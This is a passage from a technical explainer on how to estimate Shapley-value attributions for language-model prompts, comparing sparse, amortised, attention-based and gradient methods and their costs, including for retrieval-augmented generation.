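| Image classifier | 16 | 1,705 | 0.00012 | 0.000035 | 0.000010 | 0.000013 |
| Trees on health data | 79 | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Trees on crime data | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

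OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight games. On DistilBERT, its squared error was about a thirteenth of permutation sampling's. Permutation sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of calls, so it would need roughly 13 times as many calls to match OddSHAP.

However, RegressionMSR did better on both neural networks in the table. All the games with 30 or more players explained models made of decision trees, which probably favors any estimator that fits trees. Thies and colleagues raise the same concern about their own tests on tabular data, but note that ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of models. For language, the evidence for OddSHAP is one game with 14 tokens, where running all 16,384 coalitions would have given the exact answer.

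### What the budgets would cost on a long prompt

The table applies these budgets to 100 sentences and to the 4,000 sentences of the 100,000-token prompt. Its costs are based on masks that delete half the text on average, so a call on the longer prompt costs $0.20 with Claude Opus 5.5. The tests on text replaced masked words with a filler token instead of deleting them, which would double the cost.

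| Method and budget | Calls for 100 sentences | Calls for 4,000 sentences | Cost for 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX, b = 4 | 1,968 | 2,928 | $590 |
| SPEX, b = 8 | 31,488 | 46,848 | $9,400 |
| ProxySPEX, 2 × n × log2(n) | 1,330 | 96,000 | $19,000 |
| ProxySPEX, 8 × n × log2(n) | 5,320 | 383,000 | $77,000 |
| OddSHAP, 100 calls per player | 10,000 | 400,000 | $80,000 |

ProxySPEX's budget is smaller than SPEX's with b = 8 for 100 sentences and larger for 4,000, because it grows slightly faster than n while SPEX's grows with log2(n). But neither formula gives the number of calls a particular prompt needs. Butler and colleagues chose the ProxySPEX formula by assuming that the number of important coefficients grows with the number of players. If it doesn't, ProxySPEX could need fewer calls. In a separate study of which training images affect a classifier, they used 300,000 runs for 50,000 images,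 about 0.4 times n × log2(n).

SPEX's budget is based on the opposite assumption, that the number of important coefficients stays about the same. With b = 4, each of its three designs has only 16 totals, so SPEX can't separate more than a few dozen coefficients.

OddSHAP would cost $80,000, the same as 100 permutation passes, and should give more accurate scores. With fewer than 40,000 calls ($8,000), it would only return the Shapley values of the trees. Its regression also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of calls, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend limiting the number of groups when the budget is large.

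### When sparsity or hierarchy fails

Repeated facts are as serious a problem for sparse Fourier methods as they are for ContextCite. In the earlier example, where any one of ten sentences is enough to raise the logit by 6, each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of those sentences has a Fourier coefficient of about −0.006. A sparse method would drop all of these coefficients because each is too small, even though together they determine all ten Shapley values.

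The usual accuracy test, R² on uniform masks, would hardly detect the omission. If one other sentence raises the logit by 2, a surrogate that includes only that sentence has an R² of about 0.97. It predicts nearly every masked prompt correctly but misses three quarters of the total effect. A high R² therefore doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values, and neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues compare their converted Shapley values with exact ones.

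Uniform masks also rarely remove all ten copies at once. ProxySHAP and OddSHAP instead choose each coalition's size uniformly, so about one coalition in 11 contains no copy, which makes these methods much more likely to detect the effect.

Methods that rely on trees tend to have difficulty with interactions that aren't hierarchical. Butler and colleagues built artificial functions from ten random groups of five players, with no effects for smaller groups, and the trees predicted them poorly. SPEX doesn't assume hierarchy, so in principle it is better suited to such functions, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail without sparsity. They offer no theoretical guarantee, and the published algorithm they adapted failed on every problem in their study until they made it more robust to noise.

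Ignoring large groups isn't safe either. Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with a method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more players. That method did very well on most of the tree models, but on DistilBERT its error was about 35 times OddSHAP's. They estimated that the larger interactions were negligible in the tree models but substantial in the neural networks.

The tests on text also used small models and short inputs. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which was tested on the trolley question, the largest language model had 8 billion parameters, and the longest DROP texts had about 1,000 words. With a larger model and a long report, interactions might involve more sentences, or more sentences might have no effect on the output.

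## Can a trained model predict Shapley values without masked prompts?

Every method described so far starts from scratch with each new prompt. A company that explains thousands of similar outputs has to run thousands of sets of masked prompts, even though the same kinds of words tend to matter each time. An *amortised model* is a network that learns these regularities. Its developer runs masked prompts for a few thousand training inputs, trains the network to predict the scores, and then runs the network once for each new input.

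Some models don't need masked inputs because a formula gives their Shapley values. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) points out that in a linear model, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its input value, if missing features count as zero. Language models have no such formula, so a network trained to predict their Shapley values has to learn an approximation from examples.

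### Yang and colleagues' predictor for text classifiers

Yang and colleagues built a predictor in 2023 because scores from standard estimators changed so much between random seeds. They computed reference scores for about 5,000 texts, using 25 sampled permutations for each. Their predictor is a BERT encoder followed by a linear layer that converts each token's contextual representation into a score. It takes under 50 milliseconds per input, compared with 3.47 seconds for KernelSHAP with 200 masked inputs.

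*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, reports a test that removes tokens in order of their scores. The predictor was more faithful to the classifier than 200-sample KernelSHAP, but less so than the estimators that use more compute. It also learned efficiently with 10% of the training data.

Yang's learning curves show the rank correlation between the predictor's scores and those from 25 permutations. The permutation scores are noisy, so even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.92 on Yelp and 0.87 on MNLI.

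The predictor also transferred fairly well from restaurant reviews to film reviews, where its rankings agreed with permutation sampling more closely than KernelSHAP's did. But the two tasks are similar, since both involve judging whether a review is positive.

A trained network always gives the same scores for the same input, but those scores still contain error. Averaging repeated runs reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the network's error, which is the same in every run.

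To improve the scores for a particular input, Yang and colleagues use *local adaptation*, which starts permutation sampling from the predicted scores instead of from zero. One way to combine the two is to treat the prediction as if it were worth k permutations and average it with m new ones:

combined score = (k × prediction + sum of m sampled contributions) / (k + m).

If a prediction is as accurate as an estimate from k = 20 permutations, and its errors are independent of the sampling errors, combining it with five new permutations gives about the accuracy of 25. Choosing k is difficult because the prediction may be much less accurate on an unusual input.

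### Why noisy training scores can be enough

Yang and colleagues used 25 permutations per training text to get stable reference scores. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that much noisier scores are good enough, as long as they are correct on average.

Suppose a training set contains many prompts like the bridge prompt, and the developer runs one permutation pass on each. About half the resulting scores for A are 0 and half are 1. If the network predicts p for all of them, its average squared error is

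1/2 × p² + 1/2 × (1 − p)² = (p − 1/2)² + 1/4.

The error is smallest at p = 1/2, which is the exact Shapley value, although no training score equals 1/2. The remaining error of 1/4 is noise that no prediction can remove.

Unbiased noise in the training scores adds its variance to the measured error, just as noise in reference scores does. That variance doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the measured error also minimises the true error. This works only if the network learns patterns that many inputs share instead of memorising each noisy score.

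Bias in the training scores is more serious because the network learns it. If the scores are 0.2 too low on average, the network's predictions will be too, and more training data won't help. ContextCite's scores, which are shrunken estimates of Banzhaf values, would therefore be poor training data for a Shapley predictor.

Noise in the scores slows training. For a linear predictor, Covert and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps but grows with the variance of the scores. Very noisy scores may therefore require many more steps or make training fail.

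The main test of Shapley values used photographs divided into 196 patches, with the patches as players. The network was trained on KernelSHAP scores computed from as few as 512 samples per image, and its predictions were checked against reference scores computed from a million. The predictions were much more accurate than the training scores. They were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, roughly ten times as many as the training scores used.

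Covert and colleagues also compared the two approaches using equal amounts of computation. They used 2,440 KernelSHAP samples per image without a network and 2,257 with one, which left enough computation to train it. The network had the lower error for collections of between 250 and 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the size of the collection. As the theory predicts, the network did poorly when trained on scores from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a substantial bias.

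None of these experiments used text. Banzhaf values were also harder to amortise than Shapley values, because their sizes varied more between images. Generated text may well have the same problem, since removing a key sentence usually changes the log-probability of a long response much more than that of a short one.

### FastSHAP: training without precomputed scores

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, skip the step of estimating scores for the training inputs. Instead of solving KernelSHAP's regression separately for each input, FastSHAP trains a single network to minimise the regression's error over all inputs at once:

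average of [ v(S) − v(empty) − sum of predicted scores for the players in S ]².

The average runs over training inputs, output classes and coalitions S, which FastSHAP samples with KernelSHAP's weights. Jethani and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough architecture, the best possible network outputs exact Shapley values if its predictions also satisfy efficiency.

A training step on the bridge prompt might start with predicted scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, B and C. These add up to 0.7, but the whole effect is 1, so FastSHAP adds 0.1 to each score to make up the difference, which gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. It then draws a coalition, say A alone. The measured value is 1 and the predicted value is 0.3, so the squared error is 0.49, and the training step adjusts the network to give A a higher score. Over many steps with different coalitions, the predictions move towards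 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

Dividing the gap equally never increases the total squared error, which in this example falls from 0.27 to 0.24. FastSHAP can make the same correction after training, but this requires the value of the empty coalition, which for text takes one call with all the players removed.

On four tabular datasets with between 12 and 96 features, the best sampling method needed at least 200 model calls per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The time savings on images were larger. KernelSHAP took 1,090 minutes to explain 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, while FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes after 146 minutes of training. Including training, FastSHAP therefore took less total time than KernelSHAP after about 134 photographs. On CIFAR-10, where the images are smaller but training took longer, this threshold was about 1,530 images.

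Covert and colleagues found that FastSHAP and training on noisy scores were about equally accurate for the same amount of computation, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

### How many explanations repay the training cost?

A predictor breaks even after

cost of training / (cost of one ordinary explanation − cost of one prediction)

inputs. At 184 seconds each, Yang and colleagues' 5,000 reference scores take about 920,000 seconds, or 255 GPU-hours. The table shows how many Yelp reviews the predictor must explain to repay that time, and how many it would take if each training text had only one permutation. It leaves out the time needed to train the network itself.

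| Alternative method | Seconds per review | Break-even, 25 permutations per training text | Break-even, 1 permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 sampled permutations | 184 | 5,000 | 200 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 123 | 7,500 | 300 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 33 | 28,000 | 1,100 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 3.47 | 270,000 | 11,000 |

The predictor's accuracy is between that of 200-sample KernelSHAP and that of the estimators that need more compute, so the fairest comparison is probably with an estimator nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Someone who accepts quick, rough scores would need to explain a great many reviews before the predictor saved any time.

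The last column is more encouraging, but it assumes that 5,000 single-permutation scores would train an equally good predictor, even though their variance would be 25 times as high. With the original 255 GPU-hours, a developer could instead run one permutation on each of 125,000 texts. Covert and colleagues leave open whether many noisy scores are better than fewer, more accurate ones, and their image results don't settle the question for text.

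For long prompts, the training data is the main expense. One permutation pass over the sentences of the 100,000-token prompt costs $800, so one pass on each of 5,000 such prompts would cost $4 million. Using 100-word passages as the players instead of sentences would reduce the total to $750,000.

FastSHAP's objective works with any number of coalitions per prompt, so the training data can be cheaper. With 64 random coalitions per prompt, each prompt would cost about $13, and 5,000 prompts would cost about $66,000. But 64 measurements provide little information about 4,000 separate scores, so the network would have to learn almost everything from similarities between prompts. FastSHAP's published tests had at most 196 players.

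### What stands in the way for generated text?

FastSHAP's network gives every player a score for each of a classifier's fixed set of outputs, which is practical for the ten classes in its image tests. Llama 3.1 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000. Covering every possible next token for 4,000 sentences would take 512 million scores, and the number of possible whole responses is far larger than that.

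The obvious solution is to give the network the response as part of its input and have it return one score per player. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) does something similar for candidate tokens. Its small network takes the language model's internal state and a candidate token's embedding and outputs one number, so it can evaluate all the leading candidates in one batch. That number estimates an attribution signal for the token, not a Shapley value for part of the prompt, but this design shows that a predictor doesn't need a fixed list of outputs.

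Free text has one advantage for training because each call measures every token of a fixed response, so a single set of masked prompts produces separate training scores for hundreds of tokens.

Replacing the model is a harder problem, because the scores describe only one version of it. A new version may have been trained on facts that the old one could only get from the prompt, and its Shapley values will then be different. If a company replaces its model every three months, a predictor that must explain 270,000 inputs to save as much compute as its training used has to explain about 3,000 a day. Fine-tuning the old predictor on a few scores from the new model might take less compute than training another, but someone would have to test that. Changing the size of the players or the way of masking text would also require retraining.

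Unfamiliar prompts are even riskier, because the predictor's output doesn't show when it is wrong. Permutation sampling provides a standard error, which helps users identify unreliable scores. A predictor trained on news summaries will return scores for a legal contract that look reliable even if they are wrong. If the predictor receives only the text, and not the language model's internal state, it may also learn what usually matters and miss the cases where this model behaved unusually, which users often want explained.

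A user can check for this without computing exact Shapley values. For a sample of prompts, run two independent permutation passes and calculate

(prediction − score from pass 1) × (prediction − score from pass 2)

for each player. The sampling errors in the two passes are independent and cancel on average, so the mean of these products estimates the predictor's true mean squared error. In the bridge example, a prediction of 1/2 for A gives products of 1/4 and −1/4 equally often, and their average is 0, as it should be. The estimate is noisy, so the check needs many prompts.

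### The closest existing predictors

As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published an amortised Shapley predictor for generated text. Liaw and colleagues' overview of context attribution lists sparse surrogates, gradients and faster ways of computing leave-one-out scores. Several recent systems do learn to predict related quantities. For example, *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses attention weights to predict the effects of removing text.

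*Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) trains a network to predict influence values, which measure how much each retrieved passage affects the quality of an answer but are not Shapley values. The network first compares each passage with the question, then compares the passages with one another. A Shapley predictor would need something like this second step to recognise duplicated facts.

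*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CREDIT, which trains the language model itself to indicate whether information supplied with a question influenced its answer. The training labels come from comparing answers with and without the information, so they need no human annotation. CREDIT substantially improved this ability in four open models. For example, when a model's answer agreed with a user's suggestion, CREDIT could distinguish answers that the suggestion had changed from those the model would have given anyway.

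This is attribution with a single player, so the leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal. Extending it to thousands of sentences would mean predicting how the credit is divided among them, and CREDIT's labels don't contain that information.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that such training can generalise. Models trained to list the words supporting their predictions also gave more faithful explanations in two formats they hadn't been trained on. In one of these, the model rewrote the text so that it no longer supported the prediction. However, generalising to a new explanation format is different from generalising to a new kind of prompt.

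*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closest to a general predictor of outputs on masked prompts. It trains Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to describe how their output would change if part of the input were missing. Without this training, Llama's descriptions exactly matched the real result only 8.1% of the time. Even a perfect version would predict the result for one coalition at a time, so estimating Shapley values would still require many predictions. Each prediction takes about as much computation as running the masked prompt, because the explaining model is as large as the model it explains.

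## Can attention weights stand in for masked prompts?

A trained predictor has to learn which parts of a prompt matter, but a language model already computes attention weights that seem to show this. Each time it generates a token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token. Using those weights as attribution scores would take very little extra computation, because the model wouldn't have to process any masked prompts. But the scores are only useful if they predict what the model does when text is missing.

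### What an attention weight measures

The attention step in each layer consists of several *heads*, each of which compares tokens independently of the other heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. When the model generates a token, each head assigns a weight to every token so far, and these weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value (the list of numbers that a KV cache stores alongside the key) by its weight and adds up the results.

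A weight therefore measures how much of a token goes into the head's weighted average, but not how that token affects the output. Suppose a head gives the sentence about the bridge's paint a weight of 0.9 and the sentence with the year a weight of 0.1. If the values from the paint sentence don't affect the log-probability of "1932", and those from the year sentence would raise it by 20 at a weight of 1, then the paint sentence contributes 0 and the year sentence contributes 2, despite its smaller weight.

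Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers, where each token's representation contains information from the tokens before it. A head that attends to the full stop after a sentence may be picking up the content of the whole sentence.

### Does attention explain behaviour?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and could often be changed without much effect on the output. The second finding is the stronger objection, because if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to see how either set explains it.

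Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their best point is that even if a model could have reached the same output with other weights, the weights it used may still have mattered. They also found that the substitute weights guided a simpler model less well than the originals did.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Attribution by removal involves a narrower question, which is whether attention weights predict how the output changes when part of the input is removed. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith came closest to testing this. They found that attention weights do predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but gradients predict it better.

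Later results are mixed. TextGenSHAP's attention weights ranked documents for one set of questions about as well as 100 permutations did. In the ContextCite tests, averaging the weights over all heads was the best attention-based method, but it was accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces answers back to planted text, also reports that simple averaging performs poorly. Users can't tell in advance whether averaging will work for a given model, so it isn't a safe substitute for masked prompts.

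### How AT2 learns which heads to use

Averaging treats all 1,024 heads alike, although they serve different functions. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the distances that the response mentions. Two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the game report.

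Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives each head h a coefficient θ(h) and learns from masked prompts how much to rely on it. For each head and each source i, such as a sentence, it first calculates

A(h, i) = (1/|Y|) × Σ over response tokens Σ over tokens in source i of the attention weight,

where |Y| is the number of tokens in the response being explained. This adds up the attention to the source and averages it over the response. The source's score is then

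score(i) = Σ over heads h of θ(h) × A(h, i).

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients. Training works as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's responses, and draw 32 random masks for each prompt. A mask keeps each source with probability 1/2.
2. Measure the probability of a sentence from the response under each mask, and convert it to a logit, as ContextCite does.
3. For each mask, add up the scores of the sources it keeps.
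4. Adjust the coefficients so that these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the measured logits.

The coefficients start equal, so AT2 begins as plain averaging and departs from it only where results from the masked prompts support a change. For a new prompt, it needs only the attention weights from the original run.

Suppose a model has two heads. Head 1 gives the three bridge sentences A, B and C average weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and head 2 gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The rest of the attention goes to the question. Plain averaging gives scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so C, the sentence about paint, ties with A for first. If only head 1's weights predict the effects of removing text in the masked prompts, AT2 learns coefficients of 1 and 0, and the scores become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.

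### What do AT2's scores estimate?

AT2's scores are a linear prediction of what happens when text is removed, not Shapley values. If the scores for a prompt were unconstrained, the ones that correlated best with the results over all possible masks would be proportional to the Banzhaf values of the logit. ContextCite also estimates those values, but it fits a separate coefficient to each sentence. AT2 uses the same 1,024 coefficients for every prompt, so the attention weights limit how closely its scores can approximate the Banzhaf values.

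Doubling every AT2 score leaves the correlation unchanged, as with the linear datamodeling score. AT2's scores therefore have no fixed scale, and scores from two prompts aren't comparable. A user could rescale them to add up to the whole effect, using one extra call to measure the value of the empty coalition. The rescaled scores would satisfy efficiency but still wouldn't be Shapley values.

One could instead fit the coefficients with FastSHAP's objective, which is designed to estimate Shapley values. Nobody appears to have tried this, although it would only require changing the masks and the loss function.

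### How accurate and how cheap is AT2?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three sets of questions about supplied text. They took 400 examples from each dataset and explained each sentence of a response separately. AT2 consistently beat average attention and a gradient method on both the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It performed about as well as ContextCite did with a substantial number of masks, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly.

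The simple gradient method in this comparison adds up the sizes of the gradients and ignores their signs. AT2's better result doesn't show that it would beat more careful gradient methods.

The learned coefficients also followed no simple pattern that would let a user skip the training. The largest ones were concentrated in the middle layers on Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the model on Llama.

Training takes 64,000 forward passes, as many as 2,000 ContextCite explanations with 32 masks each or 250 with 256 masks each. After that, explaining a HotpotQA answer from Llama took less than half as long as one forward pass on an A100 GPU. ContextCite needs at least 32 forward passes for similar accuracy.

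That speed is for short prompts. The test articles had at most 20,000 characters, or around 5,000 tokens, so accuracy on a 100,000-token prompt is unknown. Training on prompts of that length would take roughly 600 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, on A100s running at 40% of peak speed.

Getting the attention weights also takes extra work. For a 100,000-token prompt and a 500-token response, Llama 3.1 8B computes 51 billion weights between the two, which would fill about 100 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. FlashAttention and similar software never store them. AT2 can recompute them from the model's saved internal states, and the timing above includes this step. It then needs to keep only one sum per head and sentence, about 4 million numbers for 4,000 sentences.

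Commercial interfaces don't return attention weights, so AT2 works only on models with public weights. For a closed model, the user would have to apply AT2 to an open one instead, with the same risks as any proxy.

AT2 can also improve answers. HotpotQA questions need facts from two passages, and the prompt includes others that are irrelevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to keep only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or 32-mask ContextCite did. They used coefficients trained on HotpotQA, so the result may be weaker on unfamiliar questions. The test also requires only that the useful passages rank near the top, which is much easier than dividing the credit correctly.

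### Where a sum of attention weights goes wrong

Like ContextCite's surrogate, AT2's linear sum can't represent an answer that needs two sentences together. It's less clear how AT2 scores repeated facts. If ten sentences give the same year, each one's Banzhaf value is close to zero, and a perfect AT2 score would be too. But a head's weights have to add up to 1, so it might divide its weight equally among the copies and give each a tenth of what a single copy would get, which is closer to the Shapley value than to the Banzhaf value. This is a guess about how the heads behave, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't report testing it.

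Another limit is that attention helps a model form probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just the one it picks. Suppose a second sentence in the prompt wrongly says that the bridge opened in 1923, and the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.5 and "1923" a probability of 0.4. A head that looks for dates will attend to both sentences. Removing the wrong one makes "1932" more likely, so that sentence's true effect on "1932" is negative, but the head's coefficient has the same sign for both sentences.

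AT2 could also give too much credit to text that repeats what the model learned in training, because the model may still attend to such text even though removing it changes little. That would be an error in predicting the model's behaviour, but it might help a user find the supporting evidence. Trinh and colleagues, who studied this kind of overlap, didn't test AT2, and as of autumn 2026 no other group appears to have published such a test.

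### Gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient methods also avoid masked prompts. A *gradient* measures how much the output would change if the numbers in a token's embedding changed slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for every token in the prompt. Computing them takes a lot of memory, and in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' timings it took more than eight times as long as computing AT2's scores from scratch.

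A gradient at the full prompt misses repeated facts, as leave-one-out does. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging gradients at several points between the full prompt and a blank one.

This average is closely related to the Shapley value. Suppose each player is present independently with probability t. In 1972, Guillermo Owen showed that the average effect of adding player i, averaged over all t from 0 to 1, equals i's Shapley value. In the bridge example, sentence A adds 1 if B is absent, which has probability 1 − t, so A's Shapley value is the average of 1 − t, or 1/2. Without averaging over t, the average effect of adding i is its Banzhaf value at t = 1/2 and its leave-one-out score at t = 1.

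Integrated Gradients follows a similar path, but it interpolates between baseline embeddings and the actual ones instead of changing the probability that text is present. A model's output for a sentence with half-interpolated embeddings isn't generally the average of its outputs with and without the sentence, so the scores aren't Shapley values.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the output and works backwards, dividing the credit for each number among the inputs that produced it. If inputs of 4 and 2 add up to 6, the 4 gets two thirds of the credit and the 2 gets one third. AttnLRP, a version for models with attention, needs only one backward pass, but it relaxes the rule that no credit may be lost or gained between layers.

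*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AttnLRP to study the mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks. It attributes the difference in logits between the first wrong token and a correct alternative, to explain why a model wrote, say, "1923" instead of "1932". This avoids AT2's difficulty with competing answers, because text that supports both tokens equally largely cancels out.

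But this requires a mistake caused by a single token. Tan and colleagues kept a case only if replacing the wrong token corrected the answer and the model had given the wrong token a clearly higher probability than its replacement.

| Benchmark | Failures | Usable cases | Average input, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 (agent tasks) | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
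| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Only about 196 of the 926 failures met the strict criteria that Tan and colleagues chose. They conclude that the attributions were informative for some failures but that the method doesn't work in every case. Looser criteria would admit more failures, but the explanations would be harder to interpret.

### A successor to AT2 for images

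*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same design to models that reason about images. Its method, vStream, learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 masks each, which takes about 4.5 hours on one GPU. The players are image regions, and vStream updates their scores while the model is still reasoning.

The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task. TAM calculates scores from the model's internal activations.

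| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Learning the coefficients turned a poor method into one that matched the best alternatives in about a hundredth of the time. Random scores should have an LDS close to zero, but theirs was around 0.3 on all four models in the study. The LDS values are therefore probably too high in absolute terms, although the order of the methods agrees fairly well with the top-5 drop.

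A small neural network did no better than the linear sum, so more complicated ways of combining the attention weights may not help much. Better accuracy would need other information from the model.

vStream did depend on its training data. With coefficients learned from maths problems, the top-5 drop on documents was 0.48, compared with 0.78 for coefficients learned from documents. Training on a mixture of all five tasks avoided the loss. AT2 seemed less sensitive, since coefficients from a general dataset worked about as well as task-specific ones. But that dataset, Dolly 15k, consists of summaries, information extraction and questions about supplied text, which are much like the tasks in the tests. The vStream result is a better guide to what happens when the task really changes.

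Kang, Han and colleagues trained vStream only on examples that the model answered correctly. When the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer, vStream's scores became less accurate about a fifth of the way through the reasoning. The researchers suggest using this decline as an early warning of failure, but it also makes the scores less reliable for explaining why the model failed.

### Attributing an answer to the model's reasoning

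A reasoning model's answer often summarises what it has already worked out, so its immediate sources are in the reasoning rather than the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also used AT2 to score the sentences and tokens of the reasoning. AT2 again beat average attention and gradients, and came close to ContextCite with many masks, when tested on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B with questions about paragraphs and opinion questions about global issues.

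These scores cover only the effect of the reasoning on the answer, but a user may also want to know which part of the prompt led to a particular step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, which scores the effect of every sentence or step on every later one. It removes each part of the prompt and the reasoning once, measures how the log-probabilities of all the later steps change, and fits a linear function to the results. With 400 parts, 400 masked calls give scores for up to 79,800 pairs.

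Wei and colleagues also tried a shortcut that sets a step's attention weights to zero in a single layer and estimates the effect on the output with a small network, instead of running the whole model again. The table compares the methods on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Each number summarises how far the log-probability of a step falls as its highest-scoring sources are removed, so higher is better.

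| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking GPT-OSS-120B for a ranking | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention shortcut, better version | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

The shortcut achieved only 35% to 51% of AttriCoT's result, even with the best layer Wei and colleagues found. This suggests that one layer's attention isn't enough, but it isn't evidence against AT2, which combines all the heads and learns from masked prompts.

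AttriCoT has an advantage in this test because it estimates the quantity the test measures. Thought Anchors, its closest competitor, also removes one sentence at a time but measures the change in the probabilities of all possible tokens, not just those the model wrote.

AttriCoT also misses repetition because it removes only one step at a time, while reasoning models often state an intermediate result more than once. A version that also removes random pairs of steps scored less than 1% higher on GSM8K. With 400 parts, it would test only 400 of the 79,800 possible pairs, so it would rarely remove both copies of a repeated result.

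Connecting steps with gradients takes less computation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses them to find a small core of important steps in solutions to maths problems. Simple gradients produced cores of about the same size as Integrated Gradients with five points, which took much more computation for a marginal improvement.

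## What do Shapley values cost when the players are retrieved documents?

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) gives a language model documents to read before it answers. A program called the retriever searches a collection for the few documents that best match the user's question and puts them into the prompt. The language model, or generator, then writes an answer from them. AI search engines work this way, as do shopping assistants that summarise product reviews.

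Retrieved documents suit Shapley attribution because there are few of them, deleting one leaves the others readable, and each may have an owner who wants credit or payment. Owners have a growing reason to want it, because people who read an AI answer often don't visit the pages it draws on. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) cites an estimate that click-through rates to ordinary search results are 62% lower when Google shows an AI summary.

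Computing exact Shapley values takes 1,024 model calls for 10 documents and about a million for 20. The table lists prices for several options with Claude Opus 5.5, assuming each document has 500 tokens and masking a document deletes it.

| Calculation | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the full prompt once | $0.02 | $0.04 |
| One permutation pass | $0.11 | $0.42 |
| Ten random coalitions per document | $1 | $4 |
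| Every coalition | $10 | $21,000 |

Apart from the $21,000, these sums are small for someone investigating a single answer, but a search engine would pay them for every query. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) computed exact values for summaries of eight Amazon reviews, at about $1.30 per query with GPT-4o. The search company Perplexity handles over 400 million queries a month, so doing this for all of them would cost $520 million a month. A small Llama model would reduce that to $8.3 million a month, or about $100 million a year, which still equals Perplexity's annualised revenue in March 2025.

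### Duplicates, partners and position

Search results often repeat each other, and many questions need facts from more than one document. For the earlier question of whether a bridge opened before a tunnel, documents A and B might both give the bridge's year, while only C gives the tunnel's. The value is then 1 if the prompt contains C and at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise.

C completes the answer in every order except the two in which it comes first, so its Shapley value is 4/6, or 2/3. A and B get 1/6 each. The answer needs the fact in A as much as the fact in C, but C gets more credit because it is the only document that contains its fact. Leave-one-out gives C a score of 1 and A and B scores of 0.

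The order of the documents also matters, because language models can give more weight to the beginning and end of a prompt. Patel and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 30 questions that each had exactly two relevant sources. Their method scored 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, at identifying those sources when they came first than when the order was random.

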